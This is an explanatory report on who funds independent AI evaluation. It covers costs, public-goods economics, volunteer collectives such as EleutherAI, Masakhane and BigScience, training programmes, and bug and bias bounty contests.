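# Who pays for independent AI evaluation: volunteers, nonprofits and funders

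## What independent evaluation needs and why it is hard to fund

AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model or system to find out what it can do and what harm it may cause. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores the answers so that people can compare models. In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its faults. Other evaluations focus on one field, such as medicine or hiring. Regulators, business customers and journalists rely on the results because few of them can examine a model themselves.

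Developers do much of this testing. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, tests a model before release and describes the tests and results in a document called a system card. Its staff know the model better than anyone outside, but their employer earns money from it. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at an October 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

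A developer can also pay an outside body to test its product, or agree to let one test it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who work for organisations with a stake in outside evaluation, point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the company controls the terms in both cases. University researchers, journalists and campaign groups, by contrast, often test a product without asking its maker, usually using the version any customer can buy.

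Papers disagree about how to classify a firm that a developer hires to check its model. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) can count such a firm as a third party, but warns that its pay may disqualify it as "external" oversight. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes it as a second party and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. *AI auditing* (2024) classes it as an internal auditor. The broadest definition of a third-party evaluator is a person or body that tests an AI system it neither built nor sells. This definition is the most convenient for discussing funding because it leaves open who pays.

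### What an outside test consumes

The first expense is skilled time. Evaluators must decide what to measure, write tasks, check the answers and work out whether a failure comes from the model or the test. Tasks that every model can solve don't distinguish between models, so new tasks must be close to the limit of what the best models can do, and few people can write them. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) studied over 1,000 professionals who do training and evaluation work through micro1, a company that recruits such experts. They earned on average 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35 to 50 percent more. These figures come from one platform and may not hold elsewhere, but they suggest that evaluators with small grants compete with the AI industry for the same people.

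Evaluators also need access to the model. Most outside tests of frontier models have used an external interface, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Testers can use this interface to send questions and read replies, but not to inspect how the company monitors the model or what the model does on the company's own systems.

Computing is the easiest item to price. The most expensive tests now involve agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser, and every step costs money. Running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through one set of Earth-science tasks cost $3,271.57, according to *EarthVerse* (2026). Running DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, through the same tasks cost $44.19, so the large bills come mainly from testing the expensive models that the public most wants to know about. A single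 pass of one frontier model through a software-engineering benchmark costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, according to *EarlyEval* (2026).

Comparing models multiplies these costs. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026). That paid for only one run of each pairing, and agents' results vary between runs. On the benchmark τ-bench, performance can drop from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when agents must succeed in all eight runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that repeating the whole comparison eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Nobody has paid that amount, which is just the original cost multiplied by eight, but it explains the article's observation that universities, government AI safety institutes and journalists now run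 out of money before they reach the limits of their technical ability.

Evaluators need legal protection because a good test can look like an attack. At the 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group concerned with the law on security research, said that existing protections covered security testing and needed to explicitly include tests for bias, discrimination and harmful output.

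Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluation of one version of a language model needs review once an updated version is in use. An evaluator therefore has to keep its staff, software and unpublished test questions between releases, even in months when it has nothing to announce.

### Freedom, capability and continuity

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) groups these needs into three conditions and treats all three as necessary. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret their results and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their infrastructure. They must be able to run tests and repeat them. Their institution must last long enough to keep assessing systems over time. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two are met.

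Independent evaluation needs freedom to publish, capability and continuity, and an evaluator can have some of these without the others. A testing firm with permanent staff, deep access to a model and a five-year contract has capability and continuity, but if the contract lets the client veto publication, the public learns only what the client allows. A tenured professor can publish freely for the next twenty years but may be unable to afford eight runs of a frontier agent. A group with a one-year grant may design a sound test and publish an embarrassing result, then disband a month before the developer releases its next model. This risk is common. All twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined ran on time-limited resources.

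In everyday speech and most policy debate, independence means only the freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and publish them without undue influence. A broader definition has a drawback, because a poor evaluator then counts as less than independent even if nobody has tried to influence it. Adan and colleagues concede that the link they find between control of infrastructure and independence partly results from their definitions. The three conditions are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. An evaluator that cannot run a test may need more computing power, but that would not help one whose contract forbids publication.

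### Why the beneficiaries do not pay

A published evaluation is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can easily shut out those who have not paid. If one hospital pays for an evaluation that finds a model gives dangerous medical advice, other hospitals can act on the published report just as readily without paying.

Suppose a test costs $200,000 and its findings would be worth $1,000 to each of 1,000 business users of a model. The total benefit would be $1 million, five times the cost, but no single user would buy the test because they would spend $200,000 to gain $1,000.

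The users could contribute $200 each, and each would come out $800 ahead. But a user who expects the others to pay can gain the full $1,000 by contributing nothing and reading the report for free. If enough users reason this way, the collection falls short and the test never happens. Selling the report under a confidentiality agreement would exclude free riders, but also the patients, regulators and rival researchers for whom publication mattered.

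Esposito and Zhang put the same point in a formula for benchmarks. A planner who cared about everybody would choose the level of investment that maximises V − C, where V is the value of a valid benchmark to society and C is the cost of producing it. A private producer captures only a fraction of that value, α, and so maximises αV − C. Because α is below 1, each extra dollar spent on quality brings the producer less than it brings society, and the producer stops investing too early. In the invented example, α is one in a thousand for each user, and a buyer would need to capture at least a fifth of the total value to break even. The conclusion that private producers underinvest follows from the model's assumptions, and the model doesn't estimate by how much.

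The argument leaves room for a buyer with an unusually large stake, most obviously the developer. A reassuring report might bring the developer sales worth far more than $200,000, but a damning one would not, at least in the short run. The developer's willingness to pay therefore depends on what it expects the test to find. Esposito and Zhang predict that this will lead to too few independent benchmarks and too many that make the companies behind them look good.

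The shortage gets worse over time because models master the easier tasks as they improve, and someone must pay for harder ones each time. A funder who thinks of an evaluation as a project with an end date will tend to pay for the first version without planning for its upkeep.

### Five possible payers

If the beneficiaries will not organise themselves, somebody else has to meet the cost. There are five candidates.

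- A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator gives that evaluator a reason to be lenient, since a harsh report may cost it the next contract. Kalkar and colleagues call this arrangement issuer-pays and compare it with the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.
- An investor who already owns part of the developer profits when the model looks good, while one who is still deciding whether to buy would rather keep the findings from rival bidders. A customer wants the truth about its own use of the product, but has little reason to publish it or to look for harm that falls on other people.
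- A philanthropist can pay for findings that nobody would buy, but also decides which dangers deserve money and may hold shares in the companies under test. Grants run out, so a nonprofit that recruits with the help of donations, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes that model-testing group doing, has to keep its donors persuaded.
- A government can tax everyone who benefits, the textbook remedy for a public good, but it may also want its own country's AI companies to succeed. Kalkar and colleagues worry about political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps in government-run oversight bodies, and a public testing office would face the same troubles.
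- An evaluator who works unpaid has no paymaster to please, but bears the cost in lost wages, and people who cannot afford that stay away. Auditors with no formal tie to a company also struggle to get information and are vulnerable to retaliation, as *AI auditing* notes, and a volunteer may have no employer's lawyer to call.

In practice, organisations mix these sources, and the funder is often not the party that grants access. METR thanks donors for its growth, but donors could not have supplied what its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in 2026, required, which was access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and non-public information about how those companies used them.

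### Structural capture

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can therefore still depend on its goodwill. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and a prominent critic of the industry, described this kind of dependence among academics in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argued that modern AI relies on data and computing power held by a few large companies, which gives those companies influence over the institutions that want to study them. She called this academic capture. Adan and colleagues discuss her account as structural capture, a term that has come to mean pressure to avoid unwelcome findings that arises from dependence on another's resources, without any explicit order.

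A developer's funding can influence evaluators even when nobody acts in bad faith. Suppose a university group runs its tests on free computing credits that a developer renews each spring. In February the group notices a fault that would embarrass the developer. Nobody from the company contacts the group, but its leader has two doctoral students whose theses depend on the credits. She decides to check the result once more, publish it in the summer and meanwhile begin a study on a less awkward subject. Each decision is defensible by itself, and an outsider who read her publications would see no sign of interference.

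That makes structural capture hard to prove or rule out. Whittaker supports the claim partly with a historical parallel, the US military's influence over American science during the Cold War. The parallel makes the mechanism credible but doesn't show how often it operates in AI research today. Some evaluators also depend on companies more than others. An evaluator that needs one company's permission for all its work has much more to lose from a hostile report than one that deals with four competitors or can do useful work with models anyone can download.

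### Why anyone does the work for nothing

People edit encyclopedias, write free software and test AI systems in their evenings without pay, although the simple theory of public goods predicts that almost nobody would. Economists have several explanations. James Andreoni argued around 1990 that donors value the act of giving as well as its result, a satisfaction he called "warm glow". Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, writing about open-source programmers in 2002, stressed delayed rewards, since visible work on a shared project shows skill to future employers and earns the respect of peers. Some contributors need the result themselves and lose little by sharing it.

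These motives mean that volunteers might be willing to run the hypothetical test. Suppose its $200,000 cost consists entirely of 2,000 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour. Two hundred volunteers could each give ten hours, forgoing $1,000 in wages. Most of them would gain much less than that from the findings as users of the model. But the work may seem worthwhile if they also get their names on a widely read paper, practice a valuable skill and enjoy catching a large company in an error.

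The same account suggests where volunteer labour will run short. Volunteers can donate their time much more easily than they can pay for the computing needed to test a frontier model. People who rerun a test on each new model get hardly any of the credit that goes to those who built it. Willingness to volunteer also depends on whether others contribute. In laboratory public goods games, players usually contribute generously in the first rounds, then cut back as they notice others keeping their money.

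## Volunteer research collectives and shared tests

A research collective is a loosely organised group, mostly volunteers, that produces shared research, tests or tools. Between 2019 and 2022, several collectives built evaluation material that few funders would pay for. Members met on chat servers, chose work that interested them and published the results for anyone to use.

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service. Its founders wanted to build a public counterpart to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. Anyone could join, and people counted as members if they considered themselves members. Somebody with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, then recruited helpers in the public channels and asked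 for a share of the group's computing. Donors such as CoreWeave, Lambda Labs and Stability AI supported the group with money and in-kind donations of computing. The group produced several language models and the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that runs many benchmarks on a model.

BIG-bench divided the work of writing a benchmark among many more people. Anyone could submit a task, and the collection grew to more than 200, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). Contributors had to explain why the ability they wanted to test was worth measuring, and reviewers judged each task against ten criteria. The benchmark's 2022 paper had about 450 authors. This arrangement suits volunteers because each person can write one task and leave without delaying anyone else.

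### Masakhane and BigScience

Masakhane works on machine translation for African languages. It started in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school. African institutions then accounted for 5 of the 2,695 author affiliations at one year's leading conferences in the field. Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020) write in *Masakhane* that few people had tried to fund translation for African languages because African societies saw little hope of those languages becoming a main means of communication.

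Masakhane's organisers set no academic requirements. They supplied a ready-made program that ran on Google Colab, which lets users run code on a graphics processor free for a few hours. Newcomers chose the languages they cared about most, trained translation models on existing parallel texts and published the data, code and scores. By February 2020 Masakhane had 144 participants, 25 of whom had contributed results for 28 languages. Later that year it had more than 400 participants, 33 of whom had contributed 46 benchmarks (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, 2020). Members also voted on meeting agendas, and organisers shared notes so that people who missed a week could catch up.

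The test sentences, like most of the training text, came from JW300, a collection of religious translations. To find out whether the models could translate other kinds of text, 11 members volunteered to check machine translations of TED talks and a COVID-19 survey. They corrected the output, often with help from family or friends, and Nekoto and colleagues measured how closely the machine's version matched the corrected one. The volunteers checked 707 translations in nine languages within ten days.

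The automatic scores were misleading. BLEU, a standard measure, rates the overlap between two texts from 0 to 100. The model for Dendi, a West African language, scored 22 on the religious text. On the COVID-19 survey, its output scored 0.3 against the volunteer's corrections, so the volunteer had to rewrite almost everything. The Igbo model's score fell from 35 to 12, while the Yoruba model's rose from 39 to 86. The samples were small, with 39 survey sentences per language and usually one checker, and the two people who checked Hausa agreed only moderately. But for many of these languages, no one had asked speakers to evaluate a translation system before, and the work depended much more on people who could read Dendi or Igbo than on expensive computing.

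BigScience was larger and had a deadline. It grew out of a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and its main product was BLOOM, a language model covering 46 human languages. More than 1,200 people registered between 2021 and 2022. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) could identify 365 of them who had contributed to the released products. Participants formed 30 working groups, each with its own chairs, on subjects from training data to law.

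Several of the groups worked on evaluation, adapting existing tests, including EleutherAI's harness and BIG-bench, and extending them to more languages. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists about 70 contributors under "Evaluation and Interpretability", though many also appear under other headings.

BigScience, a project with hundreds of volunteers, made decisions by consensus. Before moving ahead, a group had to address the concerns of everyone who was affected by the decision or had relevant expertise. This was slow, and the project could not postpone its supercomputer time. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had helped start the project, often stepped in with its own salaried staff, including one full-time and one part-time programme manager, to keep work on schedule. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked at Hugging Face, think it "far from certain" that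 the project would have achieved as much without those resources.

In both projects, the number of members was also a poor guide to how many people did the work. Fewer than a third of BigScience's registrants made a traceable contribution, and about one in twelve of Masakhane's participants submitted a benchmark. Some of the others may have helped in ways that left no record, such as answering questions or commenting on drafts.

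### What volunteers get instead of wages

When BigScience ended, its organisers asked participants why they had joined. Most of those who answered had received no explicit payment. They wanted to learn something or believed in the project's goals, and almost 70 percent said they would take part in a successor. But only 24 people answered, and those who had lost interest were probably less likely to do so. Akiki and colleagues add other motives from their own experience as organisers, including visibility, job prospects, co-authorship and professional contacts.

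Authorship is the reward that collectives can give most easily. The BLOOM paper named its contributors group by group. Masakhane listed ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", as first author to represent the whole community, and its first paper listed everyone else in random order to protest the status of being named first. Working in public puts this reward at risk. Phang and colleagues complain that outsiders could take ideas from EleutherAI's open channels and publish them without credit, and that a well-funded laboratory could finish the experiments sooner, but they decided to accept the loss.

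Volunteers also learned skills. In a voluntary Masakhane survey in February 2020, 32 of the 37 respondents (86.5 percent) said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. More than ten participants went on to publish at conference workshops. At EleutherAI, some people with little background in computer science became core contributors or led projects within weeks. Phang and colleagues present this as anecdote, however, and don't say how many newcomers tried and gave up.

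Volunteers also gained a say in what gets tested. A commercial developer choosing languages for a benchmark has a reason to start with those of its largest markets, whereas someone could contribute a Masakhane benchmark for a small language just because they wanted one. The clearest advantage of volunteer labour over the other ways of paying for evaluation is that volunteers can act without first persuading a customer or a grant committee.

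But only people who can afford to take part can make that choice. BigScience had no money to pay contributors or cover expenses other than computing. Free processors removed one obstacle for Masakhane's members, but they still faced expensive flights and visa refusals when they wanted to meet other researchers. BigScience's participants also criticised the dominance of English, and meetings were hard to schedule across every continent. Surveys of participants cannot measure how many people these obstacles kept out.

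Volunteers also work in very different circumstances. BigScience never became a legal entity, partly because that would have taken too long, and its informality allowed people in industry to join without formal approval from their managers. Some of them were presumably drawing a salary while they contributed. Academics could count the resulting papers towards their careers. A hobbyist who did the same work after a shift in an unrelated job used their own free time and covered any expenses themselves.

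### Who keeps the harness working

Most of these rewards go to people who make something new, but EleutherAI's harness needs people to maintain it for years. Each new model may need a new connection, each new benchmark needs code, and users report errors in the old code. The study *Towards Evaluation Engineering* gives some idea of the volume. Its dataset contains about 20,000 classified GitHub issues, which are public notes where users and developers report software faults and request changes.

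Small choices in this code can change a result greatly. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested EleutherAI's own model GPT-NeoX-20B in two ways on a set of easy science questions. The model scored 72.4 percent when the program compared the probability the model assigned to the text of each possible answer. When the prompt listed the answers with letters and the model had to choose a letter, it scored 26.5 percent, about what guessing would achieve with four options. The model could answer many of the questions but failed to follow the lettered format.

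Somebody therefore has to decide which format the harness uses unless the user changes it. The maintainers apply four rules in order:

1. If the people who train language models broadly agree on a procedure, use theirs.
2. Otherwise, use the benchmark's official procedure if it has a clear one.
3. Otherwise, follow any broad agreement among people who evaluate models.
4. If several versions remain in common use, choose among them, giving priority to those in papers about training models.

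Biderman and colleagues give practical reasons for putting the people who train models first. Trainers are harder to persuade than evaluators. Many keep their models private, so outsiders who want comparable scores must copy their methods. Trainers also use new models before anyone else and often learn sooner how best to test them. Many users will follow them anyway, because they have "substantial social and political power within the field".

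Developers can therefore influence an independent tool without giving it money. The rule makes scores easier to compare, and a user can change the wording of a test by editing one line of a settings file. But if developers settle on a format that favors their models, the harness's maintainers will tend to adopt it. Developers also respond to the maintainers' choices. Some have trained models to match the format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face ran using the harness, down to the separator symbols in particular versions of the code.

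Many users of EleutherAI's harness, *lm-eval* for short, could afford to pay for its upkeep, but they can download it free and leave the repairs to others. According to the 2024 description of the harness, hundreds of papers had used it and dozens of organisations, including the chipmaker NVIDIA, had run it internally.

For its first two and a half years, EleutherAI relied on people's spare time. Members would start a project with enthusiasm, then drift away, miss deadlines or never deliver. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI reported that many core members had taken jobs elsewhere or founded their own organisations, and concluded that doing advanced AI research on top of a forty-hour week was unsustainable for most contributors. In early 2023 it became a nonprofit research institute, to be funded by donations and grants, and announced that more than twenty regular contributors were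 doing research full-time.

Incorporation gave donors an organisation they could fund. Shivanshu Purohit, one of the institute's first leaders, told The NonProfit Times that incorporating had made it possible to get money from Hugging Face and Stability AI. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* also named CoreWeave, Lambda, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, as funders. Some of these donors had a commercial interest in how openly available models scored. That doesn't prove they influenced any test, and because the harness's code is public, other people could notice a suspicious change. OpenAI had also started as a nonprofit, and when Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, asked large foundations for money, they often wanted to know "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?", according to The Chronicle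 of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

By December 2026 EleutherAI had 15 full-time and part-time staff, working with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Its Discord server was still open. The harness is still in active development, but a very small group runs it. Three people signed the notes for version 0.4.5, according to a copy kept by Safety CLI, a software security service. Two of them, Baber Abbasi and Lintang Sutawika, signed EleutherAI's notes for version 0.4.8 and thanked many outsiders for adding tests, several of them in Arabic. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues released version 0.4.12 in May 2026 (*EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, 2026). They listed affiliations including Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and the French developer Mistral AI. An affiliation doesn't show whether an employer paid for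 the hours, so it is unclear how much of the maintenance is paid work.

Becoming a nonprofit allowed EleutherAI to employ people, but it didn't make upkeep any more attractive to contributors or donors. A rich university's backing doesn't guarantee upkeep either. HELM, a Stanford University framework that also runs benchmarks and publishes rankings, went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will look after the code as best they can, but nobody will add new evaluations to the rankings. Existing tests may stop working as companies change their interfaces or withdraw old models.

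### ForHumanity and the EvalEval Coalition

Volunteers also write rules for auditors. ForHumanity, a US public charity with a sister association in France, draws on more than 3,200 contributors to draft audit criteria, certification schemes and courses, though the number who draft regularly may be far smaller. Its charity status lets it accept tax-deductible gifts in the United States. The licence on its documents forbids commercial use and altered versions, so an audit firm would need permission to build a paid service on the text, and ForHumanity could charge for that permission.

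ForHumanity's contributors produce documents such as *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0*, which is for organisations that buy AI, algorithmic and autonomous (AAA) systems. It covers what to ask of a seller, which risks to assess and which uses to rule out. ForHumanity describes its drafting process as open and transparent, and says it crowdsourced the interpretation of national laws behind its list of prohibited systems.

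Written criteria can still leave the hardest decisions to the organisation under audit. The guidance defines "adverse impact" as a selection rate below a fairness threshold, such as 70, 80 or 90 percent, and lets an ethics committee set the threshold. Suppose a hiring system selects 50 of every 100 men and 38 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 76 percent of the men's, so an auditor following the volunteers' criteria would find adverse impact if the committee had set the threshold at 80 percent, but not if it had chosen 70 percent.

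The EvalEval Coalition, short for "Evaluating Evaluations", studies how people test AI and report the results. EleutherAI founded it with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh. It looks more like an academic collaboration than a collective organized on a chat server. Its papers have dozens of authors, most of whom list a university, research institute or company. Their employers probably pay much of the cost, although some authors list no employer.

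The coalition compared social impact testing by developers and outsiders in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which divides its 35 authors into leads, top contributors, advisers and others. They disclosed that some members had contributed to models or evaluations in the study, and said they had applied the same procedure to all the material. Disclosure is a weaker protection than keeping those members away from their own work, but complete separation would be difficult for a coalition that recruits from a small field.

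The coalition also maintains shared records. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a score, so readers had nothing to check it against. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5 percent threshold about half the time. The database includes results from EleutherAI's harness and HELM, among other tools, so it depends partly on the same few maintainers.

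### Training programmes and hackathons

Many people now start in AI safety through a fixed-term programme. AI Safety Camp forms teams that work part-time and online, generally without pay. Apart Research runs hackathons where teams produce a short piece of research over a few days, sometimes for a prize. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pays participants a stipend and pairs them with experienced researchers for several months.

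EleutherAI ran its own programme, the Summer of Open AI Research, with no budget. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, Apart, the AI company Cohere and other organisations offered 12 projects. The organisers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. They accepted 142 people, of whom 99 were still active at the end, according to EleutherAI's May 2026 retrospective. By then, at least four papers had reached conference workshops, and most of the participants who worked on them had never published before.

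Little of this output was evaluation. The four papers covered piano music, audio compression, a method for reducing false statements by language models, and the weak spatial understanding of models that process images. Only the last is plainly about finding a fault in existing systems. MATS has produced work closer to the subject. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists MATS as an affiliation for both lead authors. It scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers from 0 to 2 on how fully each explained its background. Reports averaged 1.25 on describing what was tested, but only 0.15 on describing how the evaluators were chosen and paid. A fixed-length programme suits a study like this, which ends when the paper is finished, but it is poorly suited to maintaining code, because participants leave just as they have learned it.

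Work done "without any budget" still takes people's time. If each of the 99 people who finished the summer programme worked ten hours a week for four weeks, they would have worked 3,960 hours in total, worth $198,000 at $50 an hour, not counting the mentors' time. Participants and mentors would have given their time for free, and its value appears in nobody's accounts.

Those who see such programmes as training point out that beginners take up a lot of an expert's time and often produce nothing usable. Two of the 12 summer projects ended after the first week. Participants reported that the programme had helped them find jobs, win places on other programmes or do better in their existing work. EleutherAI chose which testimonials to publish, and an ambitious applicant might have found a job anyway, so these reports are weak evidence of the programme's effect. Comparing participants with some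 of the more than 350 rejected applicants would be more informative.

The argument that participants are cheap labour starts from the same figures. With more than three applicants for every place, an organiser has little reason to offer pay. Mentors usually propose the projects and keep the benefits of a finished paper or tool, while participants who leave halfway may get nothing. Esposito and Zhang found that commercial platforms, by contrast, pay experts well for related work. The objection is strongest when a participant does a job the host would otherwise have hired someone to do, and weakest when a mentor spends more time teaching than the result is worth. The same programme can include both cases, and a person's third unpaid project is harder to defend as training than their first.

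A stipend helps people who could not otherwise leave a job for several months, but they have to win a place first. One participant in EleutherAI's summer programme, a physicist who later joined MATS, believed his unpaid project had made the difference to how he came across as a candidate. If selectors for paid places reward earlier unpaid research, people who cannot afford to work unpaid are still at a disadvantage.

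## Bounties, contests and public testing events

A bounty pays outsiders only for the faults they find, not for the time they spend looking. Software companies began offering bug bounties in the 1990s to learn about security holes before criminals did. Bounties and contests for AI models use much of the same procedure, although a model's faults are harder to define and judge than security holes.

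### How a software bug bounty works

The company first publishes a scope, which lists the products outsiders may test, the faults it will pay for and the methods it forbids. People who probe a system without this permission risk legal trouble. Suppose a tester finds that changing one digit in an online shop's web address opens another customer's invoice. She writes a report explaining how to reproduce the fault and what harm it could do, then sends it to the company directly or through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which handle reports for many companies.

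A reviewer repeats her steps, checks that the fault is new and within scope, and rates its severity, which affects the payment. OpenAI pays up to $30,000 for a critical fault in a core product such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Most bounties pay only the first person to report a fault, so a second tester who spent a week finding the same invoice problem would get nothing. Testers usually have to keep the fault secret until the company has had time to fix it.

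Reviewing reports takes skilled labour, and AI has made bad ones very easy to produce. By October 2026 Google had suspended its bounty for open-source software, which paid up to $31,337, because it was receiving so many machine-written reports. Many such reports describe faults that don't exist or that nobody could exploit, according to Garland (2026), *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*. Google promised an update on the programme in early 2027.

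### When the fault is a model's behaviour

The invoice fault is in the code, where an engineer can find it, but a language model may give a harmful answer once and a harmless answer to the same question a minute later. OpenAI's safety bounty rules (2026) therefore require that an attack that hijacks an AI agent through planted text work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in five doesn't qualify, though it could still harm many people if the agent has millions of users.

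Testers also need a standard to judge a model's behaviour against. Lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot invented. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) ask whether such errors are part of the model's known failure rate or a deeper problem that calls for a warning. They count behaviour as a flaw if it is unexpected and falls outside the stated purpose and limits of the model's design. It is therefore hard to show that a model is flawed if its developer never states what it is for.

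Bias is also harder to repair. An engineer might fix the invoice fault in an afternoon, but removing a bias may require new training data or withdrawing the whole product. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) lists this difficulty among the reasons companies may hesitate to invite reports, along with the fear that offering a bounty amounts to admitting bias and the work of checking false reports.

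### From Twitter to Humane Intelligence

A bias bounty pays for evidence of unfair or exclusionary behaviour. Twitter ran the first in 2021. In 2020, users had complained that its photo-cropping tool was racist, after one showed that it repeatedly cropped Barack Obama out of an image that also included a white politician. Twitter's own study confirmed that the tool treated people unequally, and the company began to phase it out. It then released the code and gave anyone with a HackerOne account a week to find further harms (Twitter, 2021).

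Entrants submitted a written argument along with code that reproduced the harm. Four judges, including Peiter Zatko, then Twitter's head of security, scored the entries. Unintentional harms earned more points than harms that required a doctored image. The judges then adjusted each score for factors such as severity, the number of people affected and the strength of the evidence. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes designing this rubric as the hardest part of the contest, because it had to be precise enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover many kinds of harm. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, objected that giving more points for harms to more people discourages entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people.

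Twitter received more than 30 entries. The first-place winner showed that the tool favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. Other entrants found that it rarely picked out people with white hair and that it favoured English over Arabic text in memes. Five winners shared $7,000. At the awards ceremony, Kendra Clarke of Twitter's ethics team said it would have taken the company a year to identify all these biases. Kayser-Bril estimated in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the prize money equalled about two weeks' wages for a software engineer.

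Kayser-Bril also complained that Twitter had opened a fairly unimportant tool, which users could already test, but not the algorithm that ordered their timelines. He put the average payment for a security fault at over $10,000 and attributed the difference to what companies stand to lose. Customers care about security, and the law requires companies to disclose data breaches. People harmed by a biased algorithm are often not paying customers, and the agencies that enforce discrimination law had little ability to examine algorithms.

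His explanation fits what happened next. Forrester, a market research firm, predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties or something similar in 2022. When Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, Twitter was still the only company that had run one on its own AI tool. They found five programmes, all American, with prize pools between $7,000 and $24,000. The US Department of Defense offered the largest pool, for a chatbot-testing contest that required no coding. The winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, showed that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

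Rumman Chowdhury, whose team had run Twitter's contest, continued the work through a nonprofit that began in 2022 as Bias Buccaneers and later became Humane Intelligence. Between May 2024 and November 2025 it ran four sets of contests. In the first, which Google's charitable arm supported, entrants looked for prompts that made language models produce falsehoods or stereotypes. In the second, they built software to detect extremist propaganda, and in the third they worked on recommending tree-planting sites in India. Each of these three sets offered about $10,000. Much of the work in the second and third sets was building new systems, so "bias bounty" covers more than testing existing products.

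The fourth set, in autumn 2025, had a $6,000 prize pool and concerned the accessibility of video-meeting platforms for neurodivergent people. Zoom, which sells such a platform, paid part of the cost through a small cash grant to support the winners, according to Zoom's *Humane Intelligence*. The grant doesn't show that Zoom influenced the judging.

Humane Intelligence then stopped hosting the contests itself. It announced in *Bias Bounty* that it would use money from the Heising-Simons Foundation to move them to Zindi, a data science platform with users in more than 185 countries. It expected that standard procedures for screening entrants and scoring entries would lower costs and bring in more people without advanced degrees.

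The rules of the first contest on the new platform suggest that standard scoring may reward matching the organisers' answers more than finding something they hadn't thought of. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026), with entries due between 28 August and 31 October, asked people to estimate where open maps of the United States have gaps, especially in places at risk from fire, heat or drought. A program ranks entries by how closely they match the organisers' answers. It also reports how the gaps fall on rural areas, tribal land and vulnerable communities, but this doesn't affect the ranking. The three best-ranked entries earn $8,500 between them, while the best discovery of a pattern that the program missed earns $500. The top three must also assign the copyright in their code to Zindi.

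Two organisations are now called Humane Intelligence. In 2025 Chowdhury stepped down as chief executive of the nonprofit and founded a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its owners' returns. The company builds infrastructure for evaluating generative AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Rumman Chowdhury*. Some of its staff helped write a proposal for government-recognised verification bodies. The nonprofit kept the bias bounties and is raising money for them, according to Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones*.

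### What a prize pool pays

Suppose 60 people enter a contest with a $6,000 prize pool and each spends 20 hours on it. The pool pays an average of $5 an hour for their 1,200 hours of work, but individual earnings would vary widely. If the organisers split the pool equally among 11 winning entries, each entry would receive about $545. A winner who worked alone would earn about $27 an hour, each member of a winning team of four would earn less than $7 an hour, and the other entrants would earn nothing.

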